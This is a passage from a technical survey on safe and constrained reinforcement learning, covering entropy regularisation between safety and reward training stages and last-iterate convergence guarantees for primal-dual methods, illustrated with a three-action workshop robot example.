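where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy and $M$ is the number of representative tasks needed to cover most of the distribution. The best comparable method without a simulator has $|S|^2|A|$ in place of $M$, and one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a grid with 49 squares and four actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is 9,604, so the simulator helps a great deal if a few dozen tasks are representative. It helps little if the tasks vary in many independent ways, because $M$ then becomes enormous. A matching lower bound shows that for some distributions no algorithm can do much better. It also shows the value of a good start, because halving the safety margin requires at least four times as much data.

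Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid with unsafe squares, where the tasks differed only in noise, meaning how often the agent's moves went astray. Finding a safe starting policy was easy, because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at all the others. Over ten test tasks, the method's regret was about half that of the best of three alternatives. All four methods started from the same safe policy and none violated the constraints, so the experiment measures the benefit of the candidate policies and not of the safe start. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, as the theorem requires, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from other distributions to future work.

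## Why does entropy regularisation matter between the stages?

Reward training can undo what an agent learned about safety, as the last section described. The safety stage can also hinder reward training, by leaving an agent that almost never tries the actions the reward stage needs. An entropy bonus keeps the agent trying those actions, but the added randomness can also cause accidents.

### How safety training closes off options

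Suppose the first stage trains the three-action workshop robot to reduce its collision chance, with an entropy bonus at temperature $\alpha$. The best policy for this objective is $\pi(a)\propto\exp(-c(a)/\alpha)$.

| Temperature | Idle | Careful | Fast | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.4 in 100 billion | 0.0007 |

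At a temperature of 0.1, the robot still goes fast about once in 200 trips, but at 0.02 this drops to about once in 72 billion.

The second stage then has to raise the probability of going fast. A softmax policy has a parameter $\theta_a$ for each action and sets $\pi(a)\propto\exp(\theta_a)$. For a single decision, the gradient of the average reward $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-J\big].$$

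Going fast earns the most, but the gradient for fast is proportional to the probability of choosing it. After a first stage at temperature 0.1, that gradient is about 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, raising the parameter for fast by one would take about 240 updates at that rate. After a first stage at temperature 0.02, it would take more than 70 billion. An agent that estimates the gradient from its own trips has the same difficulty, because it gets no information about fast until it happens to go fast.

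An engineer might not notice that the robot was stuck. Careful still has a probability of 0.7%, which is enough for the reward stage to find it, so the robot would soon choose it on nearly every trip. It would then earn 6 at a cost of 0.1, well within a limit of 0.2, but the best feasible policy earns 7.

Switching to the natural policy gradient, the optimiser used in the analysis of CRPO, solves part of the problem because it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the action's reward. With exact rewards and a step size of 0.1, fast would overtake careful after 50 reward steps, even starting from the last row of the table. But the robot can't learn the reward for going fast if it never goes fast.

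Entropy also matters when several actions are equally safe. Suppose two aisles are both free of collisions and the robot takes each half the time. The exact gradient doesn't change the policy, because neither aisle is better, but updates from individual trips do. If each safe trip counts as 1 and the update subtracts no baseline, one trip down the left aisle raises its probability to 52.5% at a step size of 0.1. The robot is then slightly more likely to go left again, which would raise the probability further. The policy is equally likely to drift towards either aisle, but nothing pulls it back, and once the robot has almost stopped using one aisle, it may take a very long time to return to it. Subtracting a good value estimate reduces the drift, and an entropy bonus pulls the policy back towards an even split. This is useful if the neglected aisle later turns out to be the quick way to the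 loading bay.

### Leaving room for lower priorities

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) presents a staged method that uses an entropy bonus for each objective to find as many near-optimal actions as possible. This leaves more actions to choose from when optimising lower-ranked objectives.

For each objective $i$ above the last, the method defines an indicator $c_i(s,a)$, which is 1 if the action's value $Q_i(s,a)$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ of the best in that state and 0 otherwise. It then combines the $n$ objectives into one Q-function:

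$$Q_\succ(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a).$$

Since $\ln 1=0$ and $\ln 0$ is treated as minus infinity, a permitted action keeps its value on the last objective and a forbidden action gets a value of minus infinity. The policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_\succ)$. At the loading bay from the section on Q-learning, a tolerance of 0.01 permits waiting and taking the left or right aisle. The robot would take the right aisle 78% of the time and the left aisle 21%, and would almost never wait. It would never take the dangerous centre aisle, although that has the highest reward.

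This is the same filter as in lexicographic Q-learning, with a random choice among the actions that pass. The method extends the filter to continuous actions, such as the joint positions of a robot arm, which an algorithm can't list and compare one by one. To find permitted actions, it draws samples from the policies it learned for the higher objectives and discards those that fail the test. If an earlier policy had become nearly deterministic, its samples would all be nearly the same action, and the method would miss most of the permitted ones. Entropy also makes the agent try more actions, which helps because the Q-functions are accurate only for actions it has tried.

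The method first learns each objective separately. It then keeps the top Q-function fixed and retrains the second, counting only permitted actions when estimating future value, and continues down the ranking. Rietz and colleagues prove that each retraining step converges to the best entropy-regularised policy within the permitted actions when there are finitely many. The theorem takes the higher-ranked Q-functions as given. The top Q-function comes from an agent that pursued only the top objective, so it has the optimism described earlier.

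They say their formula gives a single scalar reward for a lexicographic problem, which seems to contradict the impossibility theorem of Skalse and Abate. But the new reward contains minus infinity, and the designer can write it down only after learning the higher Q-functions. It also doesn't reproduce the full ranking of policies, because every policy that takes a forbidden action, however rarely, scores minus infinity.

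The first experiment was a two-dimensional navigation task in which an agent had to reach the top of a map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Combining the two separately trained Q-functions without retraining produced an agent that never hit the obstacle but sometimes got trapped inside it. Retraining the second Q-function taught the agent to back out and go around. This required no new trips through the map, because the method could reuse the recorded data after deleting the forbidden actions. The retrained agent did about as well as a path-planning algorithm.

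Rietz and colleagues compared the method with five alternatives, including versions of PPO and soft actor-critic that penalised departures from the earlier safe policy, and a version of their own method that subtracted 100 from the reward for each forbidden action instead of excluding it. Only the full method avoided collisions while learning to reach the goal. It earned less reward than some of the others, which took a short cut through the obstacle. In a second task, a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions had to reach a target without entering a forbidden block. The method avoided the block even before retraining, while an agent that added the two Q-functions moved through it.

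These results are good evidence for excluding actions instead of penalising them, but weaker evidence for entropy regularisation, because none of the five alternatives was the same method with less regularisation. The tolerances also have to be set by hand. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the Q-function in a few important states to find values that exclude the unwanted actions.

### Adjusting entropy and safety together

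A designer who doesn't know the right temperature can let the algorithm find it. SAC-Lagrangian, which Yang and colleagues used to train their safe guide and credit to Sehoon Ha and colleagues, treats randomness as a second constraint. The designer sets a cost limit $d$ and a minimum entropy $\bar H$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^r(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\,Q^c(s,a)\big],$$

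where $Q^r$ and $Q^c$ are the estimates for reward and cost. Both weights adjust during training. The temperature $\alpha$ rises when the policy's entropy is below $\bar H$ and falls when it is above. The safety weight $\beta$ is an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on cost.

For the workshop robot with a cost limit of 0.2 and a temperature of 1, the safety weight would settle at about 12.7, which gives nearly the 75/25 mix, as in the LexiSafe example. The entropy bonus solves a problem from the section on weighted sums, where every mix of careful and fast was equally good at the right safety weight. With the bonus, each weight has a single best mix, and the weight can rise or fall until that mix meets the limit.

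Setting the minimum entropy too high reduces reward. The 75/25 mix has an entropy of 0.56, and the maximum for three actions is 1.10. If the designer required 0.9, the temperature would settle at about 2.6 and the safety weight at about 15. The robot would idle on 11% of its trips just to meet that minimum, and its reward would fall to 6.4.

Random actions don't guarantee that an agent explores. A robot that steps left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up only about ten steps from where it started, although its actions have the highest possible entropy. This is why Yang and colleagues' safe guide needed a bonus for movement as well as for entropy. The pre-trained actor-critic agent also had an entropy bonus but adapted badly to their real task, so keeping some randomness between the stages is not enough for the second stage to succeed.

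### Staying away from the edge

Entropy helps later learning, as described above. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) argues that it also makes the final policy safer by steering the agent away from states where a mistake would be fatal.

Massiani and colleagues define safety as never entering a set of failure states. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with $k$ viable actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most $\ln k$. On a grid with four moves, a square beside a cliff has only three viable moves, so the maximum entropy there is 1.10, compared with 1.39 in the open. An entropy bonus at every step therefore encourages the agent to avoid the cliff edge and, more weakly, the squares that lead to it. They prove that the total entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises.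 They call this a form of robustness, but their evidence that it protects the agent from disturbances is experimental.

The agent usually doesn't know which actions are viable, so a penalty for failure replaces the constraint. No finite penalty makes the resulting policy completely safe, because an entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability. But a large enough finite penalty provably makes the probability of each non-viable action as small as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action is safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure, so an agent that always takes its most likely action is safe too. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions.

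The penalty has to grow with the temperature. Suppose it makes a fatal action 20 points worse than the best one. At temperature 1, the agent is two billionths as likely to take the fatal action as the best one, but at temperature 10 it is 14% as likely. Discounting also shrinks the penalty when the crash is delayed. At a discount factor of 0.95, if the crash comes 50 steps after the action that makes it unavoidable, only 8% of the penalty counts when the agent chooses that action.

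In the grid experiment, the most likely path moved further from the cliff as the temperature rose, and took longer to reach the goal. Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic agents on two simulated control tasks without disturbances, using 25 random seeds for each temperature. They tested each agent's most likely actions over 100 episodes with random noise added. In the first task, the agent balanced a pendulum and received more reward for leaning it towards 40°, which the motor was too weak to hold. Letting the pendulum fall past 90° incurred a penalty of 90. The table shows how often the agent kept it from falling that far. The agent's own control signal ranged from −2 to 2.

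| Largest disturbance | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 42% | 66% |

Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright, so they earned less reward but had more room for error.

The second task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, gave less consistent results. With disturbances half as large as the strongest control signal, agents trained at temperature 0.1 stayed up in 31% of episodes, compared with 92% at 0.8 and 83% at 1.0. The results varied widely between seeds. Higher temperatures made the gait slower, and some agents learned to stand still. A very high temperature can therefore produce the same inactivity as a very strict safety constraint.

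### When randomness is the danger

The obvious objection to entropy regularisation is that random actions cause accidents. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal action at each step has a 63% chance of taking one within 1,000 steps. *SafeTAC* (Kim, Heo and Oh) raises this objection against soft actor-critic and the safe methods built on it. The best policy under the usual entropy bonus can sample unnecessary actions, and one of them may lead to a state the agent can't recover from.

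A proposed alternative is Tsallis entropy, a measure of randomness with an adjustable index $q$. It equals ordinary entropy at $q=1$ and $1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2$ at $q=2$. With ordinary entropy, the slope of the bonus is infinite where an action's probability is zero, so every action gets some probability, however bad it is. At $q=2$ the slope there is finite, so a sufficiently bad action gets a probability of exactly zero.

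If the safety stage used Tsallis entropy at a temperature of 0.1, the robot would idle 75% of the time, be careful 25% and never go fast. Ordinary entropy gives nearly the same policy, except that the robot goes fast 0.5% of the time. Tsallis entropy therefore removes the risk of going fast, which is right if the robot should never do so, but not if the reward stage needs that action for the 75/25 mix. The robot would try going fast during the safety stage only at temperatures above 0.45.

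Kim and colleagues combine Tsallis entropy with a constraint on the average cost of the worst outcomes, and update the policy in small steps without a multiplier. They tested the method on three simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and on a real wheeled robot trained in simulation. They report almost no constraint violations. Their further tests varied the policy's shape, the update rule and the cost estimates, but not the type of entropy, so it is hard to say how much of this result is due to Tsallis entropy. The policy is a mixture of bell curves, which gives every possible action some probability, so in practice the method can make bad actions rare but cannot rule them out.

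### Limiting randomness to permitted actions

Another reply to the objection is to leave the learner random and block dangerous actions before they happen. In *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a learner with an entropy bonus suggests an action. If an external rule forbids it, a separate component replaces it with the nearest permitted action. The learner's value estimates count only permitted actions, as in lexicographic Q-learning.

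With 100,000 steps of experience per Atari game, the method's average score was 3.02, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The earlier method it extends scored 2.07. Removing the guard lowered the score in all six games tested. In Seaquest, the median time before the first rule violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the next-best safety method, and the agent explored almost as widely as one with no restrictions. But a guard that blocks every forbidden action should allow no violations, so either the rule missed some dangers or the test ran the learner without its guard.

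The theory doesn't quite match the algorithm. Cai and colleagues prove convergence for an agent that always picks the best permitted action, with no entropy bonus. Their printed learning target also subtracts the entropy term where it should add it. The value estimates are calculated as if a forbidden action's probability were shared proportionally among the permitted ones, but the guard gives all of it to the nearest permitted action. If the robot's learner proposes idle 6% of the time, careful 25% and fast 69%, and the rule forbids fast, the estimates are based on the robot being careful 81% of the time. If careful is the nearest action to fast, the robot will be careful 94% of the time.

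The main limitation is that somebody has to write the rule, which is feasible for a speed limit near a doorway but much harder for "don't startle the person carrying glass". A designer who could list every dangerous action in advance would have little need for a safety stage.

### Lowering the temperature over time

A designer can also keep the temperature high while the agent is learning and reduce it before the agent does anything important. The appeal is clear from how much harm a fixed temperature can allow. The best entropy-regularised policy for cost alone scores at least as well as the safest policy, so its extra cost is at most the bonus it collects. With $|A|$ actions, this gives

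$$C(\pi)-C_{\min}\le\frac{\alpha\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With three actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the temperature must be below about 0.002 to guarantee an extra cost of at most 0.2. In the single-decision example, a robot trained at that temperature would go fast less than once in $10^{119}$ trips. The bound is pessimistic, but it suggests that a single temperature often can't both keep the extra cost low and keep the policy exploring.

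Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature where robustness matters, because the agent would move back towards the edge. They instead propose training at a high temperature and then always taking the most likely action. The agent then keeps its distance from danger but no longer acts at random.

Always taking the policy's most likely action works when the aim is to avoid failure entirely, but it can exceed a limit on average cost. If the robot's limit were 0.35, its best policy would go fast 62.5% of the time. Taking the most likely action would make it go fast on every trip, raising its average cost to 0.5.

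### Exploring states within a cost limit

The remaining reply is to reward visiting many different states instead of rewarding random actions. A robot can see a whole corridor by walking steadily down it, without choosing any action at random. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) maximises the entropy of the states an agent visits, subject to a limit on its total cost per episode. It estimates this entropy from the distances between visited states, so it doesn't have to model how often the agent visits each one, and it enforces the cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Yang and Spaan prove that the multiplier converges close to its best value if each policy update is nearly optimal and the problem is curved enough, which may require an extra regularisation term. They report that the resulting policies explored safely and made later tasks safer and faster to learn.

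Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, proved a stronger result for a similar goal, the entropy of the state–action pairs an agent visits. Ordinary value functions don't apply because this entropy isn't a sum of fixed rewards. At each update, their method estimates how often the current policy visits each pair and gives rarely visited pairs a higher temporary reward. A pair that takes up 1% of the agent's time gets 2.3 units more than one that takes up 10%. If the policy exceeds the limit, the method also subtracts a cost term proportional to the excess. It then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

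They prove that the final policy, not just an average over training, comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of both the best possible entropy and the cost limit, on average over training runs. The main assumptions are finitely many states and actions, a smooth, locally invertible map from the policy's parameters to how often it visits each state, and a finite Lagrange multiplier for which the Lagrangian and constrained problems agree. This last assumption is weaker than Slater's condition. The number of trajectories grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

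In practice the method was much steadier than a primal-dual alternative. Near the end of training on a grid world, 92% of its policies were within 0.01 of meeting the limit, compared with 51% for the alternative. On a cart-and-pole task with continuous states, which the theorem doesn't cover, the figures were 94% and 53%. Larger penalties mostly slowed training. Wolf and colleagues don't guarantee safety during training, so an agent that explores this way still needs a simulator or other protection while it learns.

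For staged training, a cost limit has a practical advantage over a temperature because the designer chooses how much harm exploration may cause, and that choice determines how random the policy is. If the workshop robot's exploration stage had a limit of 0.05, its most random feasible policy would idle 63% of the time, be careful 34% and go fast 3%, which is enough for the reward stage to learn from. With a limit of 0.2, it would choose all three actions equally often and have as many collisions as the limit allows before it started to learn the task.

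## When do these schemes converge, and to what?

The exploration method of Wolf and colleagues has a guarantee for the last iterate, whereas most theorems about primal-dual training cover only an average over training. Entropy regularisation is one of the main ways to extend these theorems to the last iterate, but it slightly changes the solution.

### Why the multiplier keeps circling

As the section on weighted sums showed, all mixes of careful and fast score the same at the optimal multiplier of 10, so nothing keeps the workshop robot at the one mix that exactly meets the limit of 0.2.

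Suppose the robot has already stopped idling and learns by natural policy gradient with a small step size $\eta$. Let $p$ be its probability of going fast and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds. Each update then changes the policy and the multiplier by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,(4-0.4\lambda),\qquad \Delta\lambda=0.4\,\eta\,(p-0.25).$$

The policy's probability of going fast rises while the multiplier is below 10, and the multiplier rises while that probability is above 25%. If training starts with a 50/50 mix and a multiplier of 10, the multiplier climbs to about 10.5, which pushes the probability of going fast down to 8%. The multiplier then falls to about 9.5, and the probability climbs back to 50%. The cost swings between 0.13 and 0.30 without settling. Over a full cycle, the average cost is still exactly 0.2, because the multiplier ends where it began, and the average reward is exactly 7.

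A smaller step size only slows the cycle down. With any nonzero step size, updating both at once also makes the cycle slowly widen.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object to average guarantees because averaging hides these swings. They also object to older theorems that cover only the limit, since a method can overshoot for an arbitrarily long time before it converges. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same lag in methods that train a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. The penalty is first too weak and then too strong, so violations alternate with excessive caution.

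Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the flaw in the averages "error cancellation". In the first section's cycle of three careful rounds and one fast one, each careful round is 0.1 under the limit and the fast one is 0.3 over, so the total violation is zero. Müller and colleagues call this total weak regret. Their strong regret counts only the amounts over the limit, so it grows by 0.3 every four rounds. Driving very cautiously later does not undo an earlier crash, and Müller and colleagues argue that only strong regret measures safety during learning.

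Their experiments suggest that the difference is real. They generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and deliberately made reward and safety conflict. The ordinary primal-dual method had lower weak regret, but it kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. As in the robot's case, the learning rate affected how fast the method oscillated but not the size of the swings.

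One response is to use the oscillation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers while it works samples its actions from the optimal policy. This suits a limit on a long-run average, but it is less attractive when a spell of fast driving does harm that later caution can't repair.

### What entropy changes

The dual function gives the best score attainable at each multiplier:

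$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-C(\pi))\big].$$

The dual function is lowest at the optimal multiplier. For the robot, it equals $10-0.3\lambda$ for multipliers up to 10 and $6+0.1\lambda$ from 10 to 60, so its minimum is 7, at the corner where $\lambda=10$. The slope on each side is the limit minus the cost of the best action, which is −0.3 for fast and +0.1 for careful. The two actions tie at the corner, so the function has no single slope there.

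As the last section noted, an entropy bonus gives each multiplier a single best policy. At temperature $\alpha$ it is

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\exp\big((r(a)-\lambda c(a))/\alpha\big).$$

The corner becomes a smooth curve whose slope at $\lambda$ is $d-C(\pi_\lambda)$. Where the slope is zero, the policy exactly meets the limit. At temperature 1, this happens at a multiplier of 12.7, where the robot's reward is 6.97 instead of 7.

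| Temperature | Multiplier | Reward | Loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 6.97 | 0.03 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 6.66 | 0.34 | 2.20 |

The last column applies the previous section's bound on extra cost to reward instead. If $\pi_\alpha$ is the entropy-regularised optimum and $\pi^*$ the true one, then

$$J(\pi_\alpha)\;\le\; J(\pi^*)\;\le\; J(\pi_\alpha)+\frac{\alpha\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

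The bound is again pessimistic, and over long tasks it requires low temperatures, which have two drawbacks. First, swings die out more slowly. The bonus damps them by adding a term $-\eta\alpha z$ to the update for the log-odds. With equal step sizes and small swings, each cycle is about 15% as large as the one before at temperature 0.1, but 83% as large at temperature 0.01. Second, the policy is more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. At temperature 1, a multiplier that is 0.1 too low raises the robot's cost by about 0.003. At temperature 0.01, the same error makes the robot go fast 95% of the time, at a cost of 0.48. Much of the theory below concerns the tradeoff between these effects and the bias.

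### The first guarantees for a single policy

*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) presents a method that minimises the smooth dual function using two loops. The inner loop solves the entropy-regularised problem almost exactly for the current multipliers. The outer loop measures the resulting policy's costs and uses them to update the multipliers by gradient descent with Nesterov acceleration, which extrapolates from the last two multiplier values to speed up convergence. After the last outer step, the method solves the inner problem once more and returns the resulting policy.

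Without entropy, the exact multipliers wouldn't be enough, because some of the tied policies break the limit. Ying and colleagues prove that with entropy, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the dual function causes errors of at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in reward and cost. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the original optimum, the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates, up to logarithmic factors. With a single constraint, it can find the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval, and the number of updates then grows only like $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. For the robot at temperature 1, Slater's condition with the careful policy puts the multiplier between 0 and 15.7, so ten halvings locate it to within 0.02.

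The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. Starting episodes in every state is enough to satisfy this, but with 10,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$, it guarantees a minimum of only one in a million. The safe step size for the multipliers is proportional to that minimum. Changing the starting states also changes the problem, because a CMDP averages its costs over them. For example, a robot that always starts at its charging station would get a policy trained for a different mix of starting states.

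Ding and colleagues removed the inner loop. Their regularised method takes one policy step and one multiplier step per round, with the same step size. It damps the oscillation with an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Ding and colleagues prove that with one constraint, the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, provided the temperature is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and the step size of order $\varepsilon^4$. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 takes a million steps of size 0.0001.

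The second method does not need entropy regularization. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then returns to where it was and takes the real step using the gradient at the trial point. This counteracts the lag that causes the cycle. The number of rounds grows only like $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, but with a constant that depends on the problem and could be very large. The proof requires that training can start in any state and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies.

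In a small test, ordinary primal-dual training kept oscillating and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. The regularised and look-ahead methods both ended with policies that met it. The regularised method's oscillation died out, and it earned slightly less reward than the look-ahead method, as expected from the regularisation bias.

Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints in tasks of fixed length, where it takes about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ rounds. They also proved the first sublinear bound on strong regret for a primal-dual method in an unknown environment. Over $K$ episodes the total violation grows at most like $K^{0.93}$, so the average violation tends to zero, but at that rate halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. They report that the method did much better with settings chosen by experiment than with those the theorem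 prescribes.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general result for unknown environments. The agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried. The guarantee covers problems with too many states to list, provided the values have a suitable structure. In finite problems, the number of episodes needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, compared with the $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ implied by the analysis of Müller and colleagues.

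Most of the gain comes from analyzing the penalty on the multiplier more closely. With weight $\mu$ and multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty makes training settle where the cost exceeds the limit by $\mu\lambda$. Müller and colleagues allowed for multipliers as large as $1/\varepsilon$, so the weight had to be tiny. Tran and colleagues show that a fixed range of multipliers is enough. The excess still matters when multipliers are large. For the robot at temperature 1, a weight of only 0.01 gives a multiplier of about 10 and a cost of 0.30, which is 50% above the limit.

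Even the improved bound is far from practical, because it contains the episode length to the sixteenth power, which is about $7\times10^{20}$ for 20-step episodes. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, which ran 15,000 updates on a small synthetic problem, the regularised version oscillated much less than the ordinary one.

### Breaking the tie with a quadratic penalty

A quadratic penalty, like entropy, can make one mix better than the others. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) penalise the square of the violation as well as the violation times the multiplier. For the robot at a multiplier of 10, all mixes of careful and fast tie without the quadratic term, and adding it makes the mix with a cost of 0.2 the best.

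The method solves the penalised problem, raises the multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation, and repeats. With a penalty parameter of 100 and a multiplier of zero, the robot first settles at a cost of 0.30. Raising the multiplier to 5 lowers the cost to 0.25, and raising it to 7.5 lowers the cost to 0.225, so the excess over the limit halves each time. The method doesn't use a temperature, so it avoids the bias that a temperature would introduce.

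Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations. They focus on the final policy partly because deploying an average means storing every policy from training. On simulated robot control tasks, the method did about as well as CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It still has an inner loop, because it must solve each penalised problem fairly accurately before updating the multiplier.

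### Dual descent with a single loop

Later in 2026, a second paper from the same group returned to entropy and the dual function. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, start from dual descent, a simpler form of the method of Ying and colleagues without the acceleration:

1. For the current multipliers, improve the policy on the combined signal, reward minus priced cost plus the entropy bonus.
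2. Measure the policy's costs.
3. Raise the multiplier of each cost that is over its limit and lower the others, with an optional pull towards zero.
4. After the last round, fix the multipliers and train a policy on the combined signal until it is nearly optimal. This is the policy to deploy.

The last step trains on a fixed weighted sum. This works because the entropy bonus breaks ties, so the problem reduces to finding the weight.

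For the robot, a single natural-gradient update with a large enough step solves the first task exactly, because there are no later decisions to consider. Dual descent with temperature 1, a multiplier step size of 10 and no pull towards zero goes as follows.

| Multiplier updates | Multiplier | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 9.93 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.44 | 9.39 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 0.31 | 8.05 |
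| 6 | 11.5 | 0.24 | 7.37 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.21 | 7.05 |

The multiplier approaches 12.7 without overshooting, but every policy in the table is over the limit because the multiplier starts at zero, which puts reward first. The theorems of Lu and colleagues assume this starting point. For a designer who wants constraints first, it is more natural to start from the upper bound of 15.7. The robot's first policy would then have a cost of 0.14, and with exact costs and this step size, every later policy would also stay within the limit.

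In longer tasks, one update doesn't solve the inner problem, so more than one is needed between changes to the multipliers. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, Lu and colleagues set both the temperature and the pull on the multipliers to order $\varepsilon$. An error in the multipliers then changes reward and cost by up to $1/\varepsilon$ times as much, so the multipliers have to be accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. Because the pull is weak, an error in the measured costs can shift the multipliers by $1/\varepsilon$ times as much, so the measured costs have to be accurate to about $\varepsilon^3$. The number of rounds is about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $\beta$ is the multipliers' step size, so it depends on how large $\beta$ can be.

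With a full inner loop, $\beta$ can be of order $\varepsilon$, which gives about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. This matches Ying and colleagues without their acceleration.

With one policy update per round, the policy lags behind its moving target, which causes an error of order $\beta/\varepsilon$ in the measured costs. Keeping this error below $\varepsilon^3$ requires $\beta$ to be about $\varepsilon^4$, for a total of $1/\varepsilon^5$. The single-loop method is an ordinary regularised primal-dual method followed by the final training phase.

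The last improvement comes from solving the first inner problem accurately before the multipliers start to move. Near its target, the natural policy gradient converges quadratically. If $L$ is the largest error in any log-probability, one update reduces it to at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}L^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.001 falls to about 0.0001, but an error of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.04, which guarantees no improvement. A policy therefore stays close to its target if it starts close enough and the target moves slowly enough. Only the square of the lag now contributes, so $\beta$ can be about $\varepsilon^{2.5}$ and the total falls to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. The accurate start adds only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates. With $k$ policy updates per round, the exponent is $2+3/2^k$, so two updates give 2.75 and three give 2.375, which is close to the exponent for the full inner loop.

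The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Coverage" means that training must be able to start in every state.

| Method | Constraints | Evaluations | At $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent, Ying and colleagues | Several | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | Yes |
| Regularised primal-dual, Ding and colleagues | One | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 1 million | Disputed |
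| Regularised primal-dual, Müller and colleagues | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 10 billion | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | Several | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 1 million | Yes |
| Dual descent with inner loop, Lu and colleagues | Several | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | No |
| The same, single loop | Several | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 100,000 | No |
| The same, accurate start | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 | No |

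The entry reads "Disputed" because Ding and colleagues write that their regularised method doesn't need exploratory starting states, while the comparison by Lu and colleagues lists it as needing them.

Lu and colleagues drop the coverage assumption by measuring how much the policy changes in every state, including states it hardly visits. The smoothness of the dual function no longer depends on the rarest state. This helps a robot that always starts at its charging station, but the experiments don't test this benefit. In both of the multi-step tasks, a cliff world with 21 states and a treasure hunt with 25, every state was equally likely to be the starting state. The single-loop method converged faster than five earlier methods on these tasks and did not oscillate. Lu and colleagues tuned all the methods by grid search and selected settings whose final policies met the constraint.

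The contrast with ordinary training is clearest in an example with two actions. One action earns all the reward, the other satisfies the constraint, and the agent must choose the second at least 70% of the time. The ordinary method was still oscillating after 1,000 updates, while the new method settled. With the published settings, the pull on the multiplier should leave the agent choosing the second action about 69% of the time, slightly less than required.

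These rates assume exact values, as if the agent knew the environment. For large problems, the paper covers log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of features. The rate is the same if the features can represent the values to within about $\varepsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 for an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### How an error in the constraint stage reaches the reward

All of these methods converge to the optimum of a CMDP whose limits are set in advance. In staged training, the limit often comes from an earlier stage, which may have stopped too soon or measured its cost badly. The larger the constraint's multiplier, the more an error in that limit changes the optimal reward.

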